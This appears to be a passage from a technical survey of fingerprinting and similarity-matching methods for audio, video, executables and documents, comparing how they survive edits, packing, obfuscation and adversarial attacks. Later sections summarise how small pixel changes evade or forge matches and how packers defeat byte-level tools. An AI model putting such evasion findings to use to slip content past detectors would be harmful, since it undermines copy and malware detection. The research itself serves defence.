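NMFP clearly has the highest detection rate, with a 95% interval of 82 to 88%. Chromaprint and audfprint are too close to rank, because audfprint's interval runs from 53 to 74%. Almost half of the matches that CLAP correctly ranks first do not pass the threshold, probably because many different recordings fit the same description, as with OpenCLIP and photographs.

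These detection rates apply to a small registry. At a false-match rate of one in a million pairs, the strictest the data could support, NMFP still detected 84.6% of the copies. In a catalogue of a million songs, that rate would produce an average of one false match per query. All the unregistered recordings were music, so the test does not show how often speech would match the wrong file.

Compression did not impair any of the methods, although Kazempourradi and colleagues did not correct for the short delay that codecs add. The edits included MP3 and AAC at 64 kilobits per second and Opus at 24. All the methods decode the file first, so the changed bytes do not matter.

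### Changes of pitch and tempo

Raising a recording by two semitones multiplies every frequency by 2^(2/12), or about 1.12. A peak at 1,000 hertz moves to 1,122, so audfprint looks up hashes that the original does not have. In Chromaprint, each note's energy shifts by two bands. Both tools therefore fail almost completely, and so does NMFP. CLAP still ranks the original first for 91% of these copies, because the shift does not change traits such as instrument and tempo.

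In a separate search, a smaller pitch shift of a quarter of a semitone was typically enough to defeat Chromaprint and audfprint.

A tempo change alters the time between sounds but keeps their frequencies. Playing a recording 5% faster also raises its pitch by about 0.8 semitones. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that NMFP also fails on speed changes, but it seems to tolerate tempo changes. The 21 versions of each recording count equally, so a Recall@1 of 90.5% is equivalent to failing completely on two versions. The pitch shift accounts for nearly one of these, and loud background music for another tenth of one. Even if the two 10% tempo changes caused all the remaining failures, NMFP would still have ranked the original first for more than half of the tempo-changed copies.

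Some hand-designed fingerprints can also tolerate tempo changes. QuadFP, which *PeakNetFP* uses as a baseline, groups peaks in fours and records their positions relative to one another. Uniform stretching changes the distances between the peaks but not the ratios of those distances. With queries at 70 to 130% of the original tempo and a registry of 100,000 tracks, QuadFP identified 92.9% of ten-second queries but only 28.1% of 2.5-second queries. A short query contains few groups of four, and losing one peak makes its whole group unusable.

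### Excerpts and background sound

audfprint, Chromaprint and NMFP all store a sequence of small digests with their positions. A five-second excerpt of a 30-second track contains about a sixth of them, nearly unchanged, and they all point to the same offset. The missing 25 seconds do not count against the match, so the comparison works like containment. NMFP and Chromaprint found the original for every such excerpt and audfprint for 92%.

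The search also finds the excerpt's position in the full recording. For excerpts and re-recordings, Chromaprint gave a position within half a second of the correct one in 98.9% of cases. audfprint did so in 88.1%, and most of its failures were queries it did not match at all.

A whole-file code instead behaves like a resemblance measure. Each bit of the ISCC Audio-Code is a kind of majority vote over all the Chromaprint codes in the file. A five-second excerpt contains only a sixth of those codes, so many bits come out differently, and the ISCC code found just 10% of these excerpts. For ten-second excerpts, the 256-bit version did better on speech (88%) than on music (56%). Some of the speech recordings lasted little more than eight seconds, so their excerpts probably contained most or all of the recording.

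CLAP also produces one vector per file, yet it found 96% of the ten-second music excerpts. A song's instruments and style usually stay the same throughout, so an average over ten seconds is close to an average over thirty. CLAP found fewer of the speech excerpts (73%), perhaps because many recordings of someone reading aloud fit the same description.

When other music played in the background as loudly as the original, audfprint ranked the original first for 88% of queries, NMFP for 91% and Chromaprint for 27%. Many of the original's strongest peaks still stand out in the mixture, so audfprint can find them. Chromaprint's bits depend on the total energy in each band, and the second song adds to that energy. White noise with a tenth of the recording's power reduced CLAP's Recall@1 to 17%.

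Results also depend on the choice of background tracks. NMFP scored about half as high in an earlier run with different tracks, so its three-point lead over audfprint is weak evidence that it performs better.

Speech in noise is harder to identify than music. In *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech*, Altwlkany, Selmanovic and colleagues (2026) searched nearly 45,000 recordings of 110 English speakers. When the background noise had about a third of the voice's power, the neural fingerprint GraFPrint matched 59.9% of segments, compared with a published 98.3% for music. The music figure comes from another study with a different setup, which may account for part of the gap. The hand-designed tool audfprint also did worse on speech, matching 33.6% compared with 63.4% for music.

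### Familiar music or familiar edits?

NMFP was trained on 10,000 clips from FMA-medium, a subset of the Free Music Archive, and the benchmark's music comes from the same archive. Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest that this shared source may explain part of NMFP's lead. They describe the overlap inconsistently, first saying that the test music excludes FMA-medium and later that they could not exclude NMFP's training tracks by identifier. If the test music did exclude FMA-medium, the training tracks could have entered it only as duplicates under other identifiers.

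Even without shared tracks, the archive's typical styles and recording quality may suit NMFP. Araz and colleagues also tested it on 3,692 microphone recordings from bars, nightclubs and concert halls. It identified 84.6% of ten-second queries, compared with 76.3% for NAFP, an older neural fingerprint trained on the same 10,000 clips. NMFP's advantage over NAFP therefore does not depend on FMA test music. Araz and colleagues did not include Chromaprint or audfprint in this test, so NMFP's lead over those tools is unconfirmed outside FMA music. The test set may also be too easy. A fingerprinting system found the correct matches before people checked them, so recordings it could not identify are missing.

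Training on similar edits seems to have helped NMFP more than training on familiar music. Its training adds background noise, room reverberation and the response of different microphones, and the benchmark simulates re-recording in a similar way. NMFP ranked the original first for all of the re-recorded copies, and audfprint did so for 85%. Araz and colleagues did not include pitch shifting in training, and NMFP found the original for 6% of the pitch-shifted copies, compared with 7% for audfprint. If familiar music were the main reason for NMFP's lead, it should have helped with these copies too.

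### Better versions of the same edits

Araz and colleagues started from NAFP and made the existing families of edits more realistic rather than adding new ones. They recorded what each change contributed, using one-second queries from the real venues.

| Training or input | Recall@1 on real recordings (%) |
|---|---|
| NAFP | 33.6 |
| More varied noise, rooms and microphones | 39.4 |
| No two clips from one track treated as different items | 45.5 |
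| Reverberation up to one second long, not 75 milliseconds | 49.3 |
| Echoes of the preceding second included | 50.6 |
| Lower frequencies included in the input | 54.5 |

The three changes to the edits together raised Recall@1 by 10.9 points, about half of the improvement, and required almost no extra computation during training. The triplet loss and further tuning brought the final model to 63.9%.

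The effect of showing the network more edited copies depended on the training loss. When each batch contained two edited copies of each segment instead of one, Recall@1 on the real recordings rose from 62.5% to 63.9% with the triplet loss. With a contrastive loss of the kind used for SSCD, it fell from 58.2% to 46.0%, although the batch contained the same number of original segments.

### Training on pitch, tempo and codecs

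Singh and colleagues trained three audio fingerprints, each built on a different pretrained network (MuQ, MERT or BEATs). The training edits included changes to pitch and tempo, filtering, and compression with Encodec, a codec that uses a neural network to rebuild sound from a compact code. The registry held 5,000 FMA tracks, but the training music came from another collection. The table gives Recall@1 for ten-second queries. The low-pass filter keeps only low frequencies, and the band-pass filter only a middle range.

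| Fingerprint (Recall@1 in %) | Time stretching | Noise | Low-pass filter | Band-pass filter | Encodec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuQ | 96 | 97 | 74 | 63 | 96 |
| MERT | 100 | 87 | 70 | 32 | 44 |
| BEATs | 84 | 84 | 76 | 27 | 33 |
| GraFPrint | 58 | 90 | 95 | 15 | 17 |
| NAFP | 39 | 84 | 96 | 18 | 10 |
| Dejavu (no training) | 25 | 71 | 87 | 9 | 3 |

All three new fingerprints far outperform GraFPrint and NAFP under time stretching, which suggests that training on stretched examples helped, though pretraining may also have contributed. Their results under noise are no worse overall, so training on a wider range of edits did not obviously hurt performance there.

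Under low-pass filtering, however, the new fingerprints trail the older ones by about 20 points and do worse than even the peak-based Dejavu, although they were trained on this edit. Singh and colleagues do not know the cause, which could be the pretrained networks or learning too many edits at once.

Results on audio compressed with Encodec depend heavily on the underlying network. MuQ, MERT and BEATs had the same edits in training, but their results range from 33 to 96%. Including an edit in training does not guarantee that the network will learn to tolerate it.

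Conventional codecs seem to need no special training. NMFP had no such training and still handled every conventional codec in the benchmark. In the speech test by Altwlkany and colleagues, GraFPrint performed best of three methods on telephone codecs that its training did not include. The three methods did not differ meaningfully on MP3 at 128 kilobits per second. Designers should treat neural codecs as a separate edit family, because MP3 results are a poor guide to how a method will perform on them.

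Singh and colleagues' results for pitch are hard to believe. They report 91% for Dejavu with shifts of up to five semitones in either direction. If the shifts were spread evenly over that range, nine-tenths were at least half a semitone, and audfprint, which relies on the same kind of peaks, matched fewer than 0.1% of speech segments after a half-semitone shift. Perhaps many of the shifts were smaller than described. In any case, NAFP also scored 91% and GraFPrint 97%, against 94% for MuQ, so the figures show no benefit from training on pitch.

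GraFPrint also tolerated pitch shifts in the speech test, matching 97 to 98% of segments after a shift of one semitone up or down, although its published training edits are only noise and reverberation. A pretrained conformer, a network that combines convolution with attention, matched 93 to 95% of segments at half a semitone but only 42 to 53% at one. Altwlkany and colleagues suspect that the conformer was trained on too few pitch-shifted examples. GraFPrint's result suggests that a suitable architecture can also provide tolerance to pitch shifts.

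That figure may be too optimistic for real excerpts. When Altwlkany and colleagues started the queries at random points but changed nothing else, GraFPrint matched only 80.9% of them. The pitch test apparently kept the original starting points. GraFPrint would probably do worse on an excerpt from a pitch-shifted recording, which combines both changes, than on either change alone.

*PeakNetFP*, trained with time stretching as the only edit, ranked the original recording first for over 90% of queries at tempos from half to double the original. The network has a hundredth of NAFP's parameters and takes only spectral peaks as input, so companies could use it with peaks they have already stored. The tempo tests don't show whether it would work on recordings made in a noisy bar.

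### Video edits

The benchmark's video registry was much smaller, with 120 registered clips and 323 others. Each clip lasted five seconds, and most came from four animated or partly animated films. Kazempourradi and colleagues made 24 edits to each registered clip, including compression, cropping, rotation, a new frame rate and insertion into another clip.

The simplest methods apply an image digest to one frame per second. vPDQ hashes each frame with PDQ and calculates the share of query frames that have a close match. TMK+PDQF combines PDQ features with information about their timing. The ISCC Video-Code summarises the clip in one code. For DINOv2-S and SSCD, Kazempourradi and colleagues either matched the frames one by one and looked for a consistent offset, or averaged all the frame vectors into one.

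| Method | Recall@1, all queries (%) | Detection rate (%) | 50% crop, Recall@1 (%) | Inserted in another clip, Recall@1 (%) | Picture-in-picture, Recall@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD, averaged | 95.8 | 54.3 | 98 | 95 | 11 |
| DINOv2-S, averaged | 94.7 | 54.7 | 92 | 96 | 20 |
| SSCD, frame by frame | 92.1 | 50.2 | 92 | 66 | 7 |
| DINOv2-S, frame by frame | 87.2 | 43.7 | 59 | 53 | 13 |
| ISCC Video-Code, 256 bits | 80.1 | 65.2 | 11 | 58 | 1 |
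| TMK+PDQF | 77.8 | 63.1 | 2 | 58 | 0 |
| vPDQ | 62.8 | 57.7 | 0 | 34 | 0 |

The learned descriptors handle crops in video much as they do in photographs, while the hashes fail on them. Every method failed on picture-in-picture, the video counterpart of the half-size overlay in the image tests.

Averaging worked surprisingly well for clips inserted into other clips. Some frames come from the registered clip and pull the average towards it. With only 443 clips in the registry, this was usually enough to rank that clip first. In a larger registry, some other clip would more often be closer to the mixed average. Frame-by-frame matching had a lower Recall@1, but it shows which part was copied, and with SSCD it located the inserted interval almost perfectly.

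Averaging also makes clips from the same film look alike, so the threshold has to be strict, and it rejects over 40% of the averaged descriptors' correct top-ranked matches. This loss alone doesn't make the ISCC code and TMK+PDQF, which have lower Recall@1, better choices. The threshold was meant to allow 1% false matches, but it let through 6.8% for the ISCC code and 6.6% for TMK+PDQF, compared with 3.6% for averaged SSCD and 3.2% for averaged DINOv2-S.

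At a false-match rate of one in 10,000 pairs, the strictest that the data could support, averaged SSCD had the highest detection rate, at 69.7%, compared with 66.4% for the ISCC code. These rates are rough estimates at best, because only 20 unregistered clips were available to set the thresholds. The 95% interval for averaged SSCD is 52 to 78%. At the same false-match rate, each query to a registry of a million clips would return an average of 100 false matches.

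## Tests on executables and documents

A cropped picture or a slowed-down song is still usable, but an edited program has to run, and a single wrong byte can stop it. This rules out most edits made by hand. Software tools, however, can rewrite nearly every byte of a program without changing what it does.

### Patches, new builds and obfuscation

An executable consists of a header and several sections, which hold the code, the data and resources such as icons. The mildest edits, such as those in the akash experiment, overwrite unneeded bytes in place, add a section or remove the digital signature. They leave nearly all the other bytes in their original order.

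A change to the source code has wider effects. If a programmer adds a check to one function and its machine code grows by 16 bytes, all the code after it moves by 16 bytes. On Intel-compatible processors, a call usually stores the distance to the function it calls, so every call across the enlarged function stores a new distance. In a large program, a one-line patch can alter bytes in thousands of places. ssdeep cuts a one-megabyte program into pieces of well over 10,000 bytes, and most pieces of code that long will contain a changed call. The 64-byte sequences that sdhash picks often fit between two calls and stay intact.

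A different compiler, or the same one at another optimisation level, also produces different instructions. *Fool Me If You Can* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of setting a register, one of the processor's storage cells, to zero. The compiler can copy the value 0 into the register, which takes seven bytes in the plainest encoding, or combine the register with itself by exclusive-or, which takes three. At higher optimisation levels, compilers also copy short functions into the places that call them, so some functions disappear.

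Recompiling a program changes its text and names less than its instructions. *SIREN*, a system that Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) built to identify software on the supercomputer LUMI, therefore computes three ssdeep digests per program. One covers the raw file, one its printable text and one its symbol table, which lists the names of functions and variables. The symbol-table digest doesn't help with most malware, because malware writers usually remove the table.

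An obfuscator transforms a program to make it hard to analyse. Many analysis tools represent a function as a control-flow graph. Its nodes are basic blocks (runs of instructions that always execute from start to end), and its arrows show which block can follow which. Obfuscator-LLVM, an open-source tool that works during compilation, can replace arithmetic with more complicated equivalents or insert blocks that never run. It can also flatten the graph, so that every block returns to a central switch that selects the next one.

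### How packing works and what stays visible

A packer writes an executable with two main parts. The payload holds most of the original code and data in compressed or encrypted form, and the stub restores them. The new header makes the stub the first code to run. Packers such as UPX also add an empty section, which takes up no space on disk but reserves memory for the restored program.

When someone starts the packed program, the operating system loads the file and fills the empty section with zeros. The stub unpacks the payload into this section, looks up the system functions the original program needs, and jumps to the original's first instruction. The original code then runs as it would without packing.

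A static measure, one that does not run the program, can still use a packed file's header, section sizes and stub, and the few system functions that the stub needs. Nearly all of this describes the packer. The payload can help match two versions of a program packed with the same tool, because a compressor that works from front to back may produce the same output up to the first difference. If the packer encrypts each file with a new key, the payloads have nothing in common.

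Some packers leave icons and other resources uncompressed, but shared resources are poor evidence of a common origin. In *Bytewise approximate matching: Evaluating common scenarios for executable files*, Jakobs, Mahr and colleagues (2025) traced several matches between malware and harmless Windows files to identical resources. Default icons made up a large part of one Windows file, AxInstUI.exe.

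Running a packed program and copying its memory should recover the original code, provided the program has unpacked itself by then. Jakobs and colleagues copied the memory of packed Windows malware when each program started and again after five seconds, then compared both copies with the file on disk. The scores were high at the start, since the stub had not yet run, and lower after five seconds, though many remained fairly high. They suggest that some programs unpack themselves into a different region of memory or into another process, while others delay unpacking because they detect the analysis. Only 1,143 of the 2,670 packed samples yielded a copy after five seconds, in part because many had already stopped.

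Loading a file into memory can also lower its score before any unpacking. A UPX file has an empty section that is filled with zeros only in memory, and these zeros alter the byte patterns that TLSH counts. ssdeep and sdhash avoid this problem because ssdeep makes no cuts in a run of zeros and sdhash ignores such runs.

### Byte-level tools on real software

Jakobs and colleagues made the memory comparison as one of several tests of ssdeep, sdhash, TLSH and MRSHv2 on tasks from forensic practice. MRSHv2 cuts files at points that depend on their content, as ssdeep does, but into pieces of about 320 bytes. It stores the hashes of these pieces in Bloom filters, as sdhash does. The test files included 3,531 unpacked Windows malware samples and over 3,000 releases of the Firefox browser.

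To compare TLSH with the other tools, Jakobs and colleagues converted its distance d to a score of (300 − d)/3. They then calculated what two unrelated files would score. Each of TLSH's 128 buckets belongs to one of four quarters, and a difference of 0, 1, 2 or 3 quarters adds 0, 1, 2 or 6 to the distance. For two random digests, these differences have probabilities of 1/4, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/8, so the expected distance is

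128 × (0 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/8 + 2 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/8) = 208

and the score is about 31. Real files can come closer by chance. Packed malware and Windows system files had an average distance of about 170 before differences in length and other header values, equivalent to a score of 43. An examiner who reads 43 out of 100 as partial similarity would therefore find it between almost any two files of similar length.

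sdhash had a different problem. Version 4.0 sometimes enters far too many items in one Bloom filter, and an overfull filter resembles every other filter. This affected more than half of over 20,000 test files to some degree. In about 3.5% of the digests, at least one filter had more than half of its bits set. When Jakobs and colleagues compared packed malware with Windows system files, over 0.5% of the pairs got a perfect score of 100. The false matches at high scores became much rarer after they fixed the program.

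Older results for sdhash may therefore be wrong, depending on the version. The error probably did not affect the akash experiment. At a rate of 0.5%, its 10,000 random pairs would have produced about 50 false matches, but Azarafrooz and Brock found none.

Results with the fixed version varied by task. All four tools recognised neighbouring releases of programs such as Firefox, and TLSH grouped the most versions together. ssdeep mostly scored zero on system files with the same name in Windows 10 and 11, or in different Linux releases, while TLSH gave them consistently high scores. TLSH did well partly because the files were similar in length, which also raises the scores of unrelated files. A fair test would also have compared each file with different programs of the same length.

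On malware, none of the tools reliably grouped samples by family, even after unpacking. ssdeep missed most relatives, and TLSH was precise only at thresholds above 80. One reason is that library code can hide what related samples share. In a case study of Zeus, a banking trojan whose source code leaked, TLSH found similarities among early descendants such as Citadel and KINS, but a later version, Zeus OpenSSL, did not resemble the others. Its developers had built in the large encryption library OpenSSL, which had more bytes than the inherited code. Shared libraries can also cause false matches. The Linux printing tool ipp-usb matched several malware samples, probably because all of them were written in Go, which adds the same supporting code to every program.

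Loading a program can also change its bytes unintentionally. A 32-bit Windows program contains fixed memory addresses, and the system has to correct each of them if it loads the program at a different location from the one expected. These small, scattered corrections lowered the scores of every tool except TLSH, whose pattern counts hardly changed. Most 64-bit programs use relative addresses and need far fewer corrections.

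Jakobs and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Pagani and colleagues for the effects of recompilation, which they did not test themselves. In that study, sdhash was best at recognising the same program after compilation with different tools or settings, while TLSH was best at recognising it after changes to the source code. ssdeep did poorly on most tasks. No single byte-level tool therefore suits an examiner who doesn't know how a program was altered.

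### Learned models that read instructions

Models for binary code similarity first translate the bytes into instructions, a process called disassembly, and usually compare one function at a time. Uhm and colleagues tested six such models on functions from 620 Linux programs and 9,565 altered versions of them.

One set of edits rewrote the code in place by swapping instructions for equivalents, reordering independent ones, and exchanging registers. Like akash's training edits, these keep the program's length, but they change the code itself. A second set moved whole basic blocks and corrected the jumps between them, so the control-flow graph stayed the same. The table gives the detection rate for pairs of unedited functions and for pairs with one edited function.

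| Model | Main input | Rewriting in place: before → after (%) | Moving blocks: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | Control-flow graph | 94.3 → 56.4 | 95.2 → 90.7 |
| Gemini | Control-flow graph | 88.6 → 55.4 | 90.5 → 85.7 |
| Asm2Vec | Random paths through the graph | 81.9 → 73.3 | 69.8 → 68.7 |
| SAFE | Instructions, with little regard to order | 78.2 → 50.9 | 76.2 → 69.5 |
| Trex | Instructions and short execution traces | 90.5 → 83.1 | 89.7 → 86.1 |
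| BinShot | Instructions in their order in the file | 95.3 → 27.1 | 97.2 → 3.6 |

BinShot had the highest detection rate on unedited functions and by far the lowest on edited ones. Uhm and colleagues attribute the drop to BinShot's lack of information about control flow. Moving blocks changes the sequence that BinShot takes as input but not the graph that Genius and Gemini use.

Obfuscating programs by flattening their control flow reversed the ranking. Genius's detection rate fell from 95.2 to 27.9% and Gemini's from 90.5 to 29.4%, while Asm2Vec's fell only from 78.8 to 59.5%. BinShot was comparatively robust to flattening, probably because this destroys the control-flow graph but leaves many instructions in sequence. Replacing arithmetic operations with more complicated equivalents lowered the rates of Genius, Gemini and Asm2Vec by less than one percentage point.

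Uhm and colleagues inserted up to 100 bytes of instructions that cancel one another out, about 25 instructions on average, at the start of each function. Genius and Gemini were barely affected, since the insertion only lengthens the first block, but the detection rates of Asm2Vec, SAFE and BinShot dropped sharply. When a jump skipped the inserted code so that it never ran, Asm2Vec was the least affected, presumably because its paths through the graph bypass such code. Genius and Gemini lost some accuracy in this case, because the jump adds a block to the graph.

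These differences closely follow the models' inputs, much as pHash's failures follow from its wave patterns. They don't show how much training could help. Uhm and colleagues propose training on edited code but leave it to future work, so nobody knows whether training on moved blocks would teach BinShot to tolerate them.

The detection rates also come with many false matches. Before the in-place edits, 99% of the matches BinShot declared were correct, compared with 83.5% for Genius. If the test contained as many unrelated pairs as related ones, BinShot falsely matched about 1% of the unrelated pairs and Genius about 19%. The 620 programs contain 226,877 functions, so at a rate of 1%, looking up one function would produce over 2,000 false matches.

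The experiment leaves out an important edit, recompiling a function at a different optimisation level. Uhm and colleagues compiled the programs at four levels, but the two functions in each pair differed only in the edit under test. They also built all the programs with one compiler, Clang, for one type of processor.

### Why agreement on labels is weak evidence

Much research on learned similarity for malware measures whether a file's nearest neighbours have the same label, rather than whether similarity survives changes to the file. Prasad and Chawla (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection*, used EMBER, a public dataset of header fields, imported functions, byte counts and other information from a million Windows programs. They trained an autoencoder, a network that reduces this information to eight numbers and then tries to reconstruct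 the input from them, and used the eight numbers as the digest. The table gives the share of neighbours with the same label as the query. The only labels are malicious and benign.

| Number of nearest neighbours | Autoencoder (%) | ssdeep (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 66 |
| 10 | 85 | 54 |
| 50 | 81 | 45 |
| 100 | 79 | 40 |

Prasad and Chawla summarise this as over 80% agreement, compared with roughly 40% for ssdeep. But half of the labelled programs are malicious, so about 50 of 100 programs picked at random would agree with the query. ssdeep is unlikely to be worse than chance at finding related programs, so it probably found fewer than 100 with a score above zero, and the missing results were counted as disagreement. For benign programs, ssdeep's agreement was only 20%.

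The source of the ssdeep figures is also unclear. EMBER does not include the programs themselves, which ssdeep needs, and Prasad and Chawla state that this makes a direct comparison impossible.

The experiment included no edited files, so even perfect scores would be little evidence of how the measure handles edits. A measure that always ranked the original of an edited program first and filled the other 99 places at random would be ideal for tracing copies, but its agreement over 100 neighbours would be about 50%. A measure that gave all malicious programs one digest and all benign programs another would reach 100% but would be useless for tracing copies.

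Labels for malware families are more specific but have the same weakness. Two members of a family may differ by a few bytes or by years of development, and their label is the same in both cases. If a family's developers always use the same packer, a model can score well by recognising the packer and still fail to connect a packed sample with its unpacked original.

Prasad and Chawla's results also show that a model can label files accurately without producing useful distances. A model based on decision trees identified the correct family for 90.6% of samples, compared with 80.2% for a neural network. But when Prasad and Chawla used the models' internal values as digests, the tree-based model placed samples closer on average to another family than to their own, while the network separated the families.

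*Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to group malware by family. Each file is turned into a grey picture, with one pixel per byte, and shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. When the network was trained and tested on the same collection, the nearest neighbour belonged to the right family for 94.0% of samples. A smaller network reached 73.1% on 17 families absent from the training data, compared with 5.9% for guessing.

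The 73.1% probably depends on having many close relatives in the collection. Each of the 17,000 test files could match any of the others, so a new sample had about a thousand relatives it could match. In a harder test, the network assigned each sample to one of five families, with one known sample of each. It was right in 33.6% of cases, against 20% for guessing. An analyst with a single sample of a new family would face a similar task.

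Deshagouni and colleagues edited pictures of the programs rather than the programs themselves. They rotated each picture by up to 10 degrees, cropped it to between 70 and 100% of its area, or added noise, and accuracy stayed above 84%. A file with the bytes of a rotated picture would almost certainly not run. None of the tested edits resembles inserting 100 bytes into a real program, which moves every later pixel 100 places along its row, with the overflow continuing on the next row.

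They say their method is unsuitable for packed or encrypted malware because images of such files lack the structure that the network relies on. Uhm and colleagues exclude packing from their experiment. A search found no tests of learned embeddings on packed files, so akash's failure on UPX files is the only result.

### Finding a known fragment in a document

For files compared as bytes, the nearest equivalent of a crop is a fragment of one file inside another. An investigator may want to know whether a spreadsheet contains part of a confidential file, or whether a script contains part of a known malicious one. *Combining AI and AM* (Uhlig, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called Deep Learning Approximate Matching (DLAM). A neural network processes a file's ssdeep or TLSH digest as if it were a sentence and predicts whether the file contains a particular fragment,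 rather than comparing two files.

The network is TinyBERT, a small four-layer transformer pretrained on ordinary text. For each of three file types, Uhlig and colleagues trained it on 85,000 files and tested it on 5,000 from another collection. They generated one sequence of random bytes and inserted a randomly chosen part of it into half of the files. The inserted part was 1% to 99% as long as the original file. To test the existing tools, they compared each test file with the whole random sequence and counted any score above zero as a match.

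| Method (accuracy in %) | JavaScript | PDF | XLSX spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ssdeep | 50.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| TLSH | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| MRSHv2 | 67.4 | 95.4 | 88.2 |
| mrsh-cf, a related tool | 81.5 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| DLAM with ssdeep digests | 92.7 | 94.3 | 97.4 |
| DLAM with TLSH digests | 87.9 | 82.6 | 90.7 |

On their own, ssdeep and TLSH did little or no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The network reached 94.3% accuracy on PDFs using the same short ssdeep digests. The digests therefore contain information about the fragment that ssdeep's comparison rule does not use. mrsh-cf did slightly better than the network on PDFs, but its digests grow with the size of the file.

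Small fragments remained difficult to detect. DLAM with ssdeep missed about 7% of the fragments in PDFs, and almost 87% of the missed fragments were smaller than 13% of the file. If fragment sizes were spread evenly, about 300 of the 2,500 PDFs with a fragment had one this small. DLAM would then have missed roughly half of these and only about 1% of the rest.

DLAM's false alarms would add up across many networks, because each network in this test recognises only one item. With ssdeep digests, DLAM flagged 4% of the clean PDFs and 1% of the other clean files. An investigator who trained a separate network for each of 100 confidential files could expect about four false alarms per clean PDF.

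The clean files contained no inserted bytes, so the networks may partly have learned to recognise random data instead of this particular sequence. Random bytes stand out in JavaScript, which is plain text, and TLSH's byte patterns would reflect them. They stand out less in spreadsheets, where most of the content is already compressed. Including clean files with a different random insertion would have shown whether the networks had learned the specific sequence.

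Uhlig and colleagues also tested one edit to the whole file, repeating its contents up to 32 times. DLAM's accuracy stayed between 93 and 95% with TLSH digests, but with ssdeep digests it fell from 91.1% for a single copy to 63.6% for four and 50% for 32. Their conclusion that DLAM compensates for the older tools' weakness with repeated content therefore holds only for TLSH digests. The results differ because repetition multiplies all of TLSH's counts by about the same factor, so their ranking hardly changes, while ssdeep uses a larger block size for a longer file and therefore cuts it in different places.

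The DLAM study uses malware detection as an example but includes no compiled programs and no packing. It also doesn't cover common edits to documents, such as revising the text, saving the file in another program or converting it to another format. The inserted fragment always kept its original bytes, which is realistic for a script copied into another script but less so for cells copied between XLSX files. An XLSX file is a ZIP archive, and a spreadsheet program compresses copied cells together with everything around them, so the bytes from the confidential file would rarely appear in the new one, even if every copied number did.

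## Worst-case tests and formal guarantees

The tests described so far apply a fixed list of edits and count the copies that a measure still finds. The resulting average is useful when people edit files for ordinary reasons, but it is a poor guide when someone is trying to avoid a match. Suppose a detector finds copies rotated by any angle up to 10 degrees, except those between 7.0 and 7.1 degrees. A test with random angles in that range would give a detection rate of 99%, but anyone who found the gap could evade the detector every time.

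In a worst-case test, the tester defines a set of allowed edits, such as all changes of at most two grey levels per colour value, and uses software to search for one that breaks the match. Finding one proves that the measure can fail, but failing to find one proves little, because a better search might succeed. Only a mathematical proof, called a certificate, can rule out failure for every edit in the set.

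Results also depend on what the attacker knows and may do. A white-box attacker knows the model, the threshold and any defence, while a black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash were notably resistant to black-box attacks under realistic limits on visible distortion and the number of queries. The same hashes could look much weaker under looser limits, so an attack's success rate means little unless the limits are stated.

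### Changes too small to see

Kazempourradi and colleagues ran white-box attacks on 100 registered product photographs per setting. With changes of at most two grey levels out of 255, too small to see, the attacks defeated every learned descriptor tested on all 100 photographs, including SSCD, DINOv2-S, OpenCLIP and the ISC21 winner.

The hand-designed hashes withstood slightly larger changes. At two grey levels, the attacks defeated PDQ on 22% of the photographs and pHash on 74%. At eight levels, they defeated PDQ on 97%. PDQ was therefore harder than SSCD to defeat with tiny deliberate changes, although it misses far more ordinary crops and rotations.

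Attackers who didn't know the target model had mixed success. Kazempourradi and colleagues prepared attacks of up to eight levels on three stand-in models and tried them on all the descriptors. The attacks defeated SSCD and DINOv2-S, but both were among the stand-ins. They worked on only 10% of photographs against the ISC21 winner and on none against PDQ. Keeping the choice of model secret may therefore help until someone guesses it.

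An attacker may also want to create a false match, for example to attach a trusted photograph's provenance record to an unrelated picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues counted a forgery as successful if the chosen photograph ranked first in the full registry with a score above the threshold. With changes of up to four levels, forgeries succeeded for 87% of pictures with the ISC21 winner and 60% with SSCD. At eight levels, the figures were 100% and 97%, compared with 36% for DINOv2-S and 5% for OpenCLIP. With PDQ, forgeries succeeded for 6% of pictures even at 16 levels.

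The two copy detectors that coped best with ordinary edits were thus the easiest to steer towards a false match. Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest that this is because the detectors' similarity scores change smoothly with the pixels, which helps with ordinary edits but also helps an attacker find the pixel changes that raise the score. The thresholds may also contribute to the differences, since OpenCLIP's is unusually strict and a forgery has to pass it. All the forgery figures are for a pair-level false-match rate of one in a million, so a stricter threshold could lower them.

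### The smallest edit that breaks a match

A tester can also restrict a search to ordinary edits. The tester picks one type of edit, increases its severity step by step and records the severity at which each file stops matching. This gives a tolerance in familiar units, such as the share of the frame that a crop keeps, instead of a detection rate at a severity chosen in advance.

Kazempourradi and colleagues did this for crops of 30 registered video clips. For the median clip, a crop that kept 90% of the width and height broke the match for all the hand-designed hashes and for DINOv2-S applied frame by frame. SSCD and the averaged version of DINOv2-S still matched at 90% and typically failed at 80%. Since 90% was the mildest crop in the search, the methods that failed there may also fail on milder ones. The search varied only one edit at a time, so a slight crop combined with another mild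 edit might break a match sooner.

White-box attacks on the same clips had the opposite result. At four grey levels per frame, they defeated SSCD and DINOv2-S on every clip, but all the hashes still matched the altered clips. None of the video methods withstood both small crops and white-box attacks.

### How DualShield works

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, a two-part defence that can be added to an existing learned hash without retraining it.

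In the first, hardening, software adds a faint pattern to a picture before it is published. The pattern makes near-copies match the picture more reliably and keeps unrelated pictures from matching it. It changes each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255. The hardened picture is then both published and registered.

The second part, randomized smoothing, takes place during comparison. The software adds random noise to the registered picture and the query, compares them, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It then uses the majority result to decide whether they match. A change that barely pushes one comparison past the threshold is less likely to alter the majority result.

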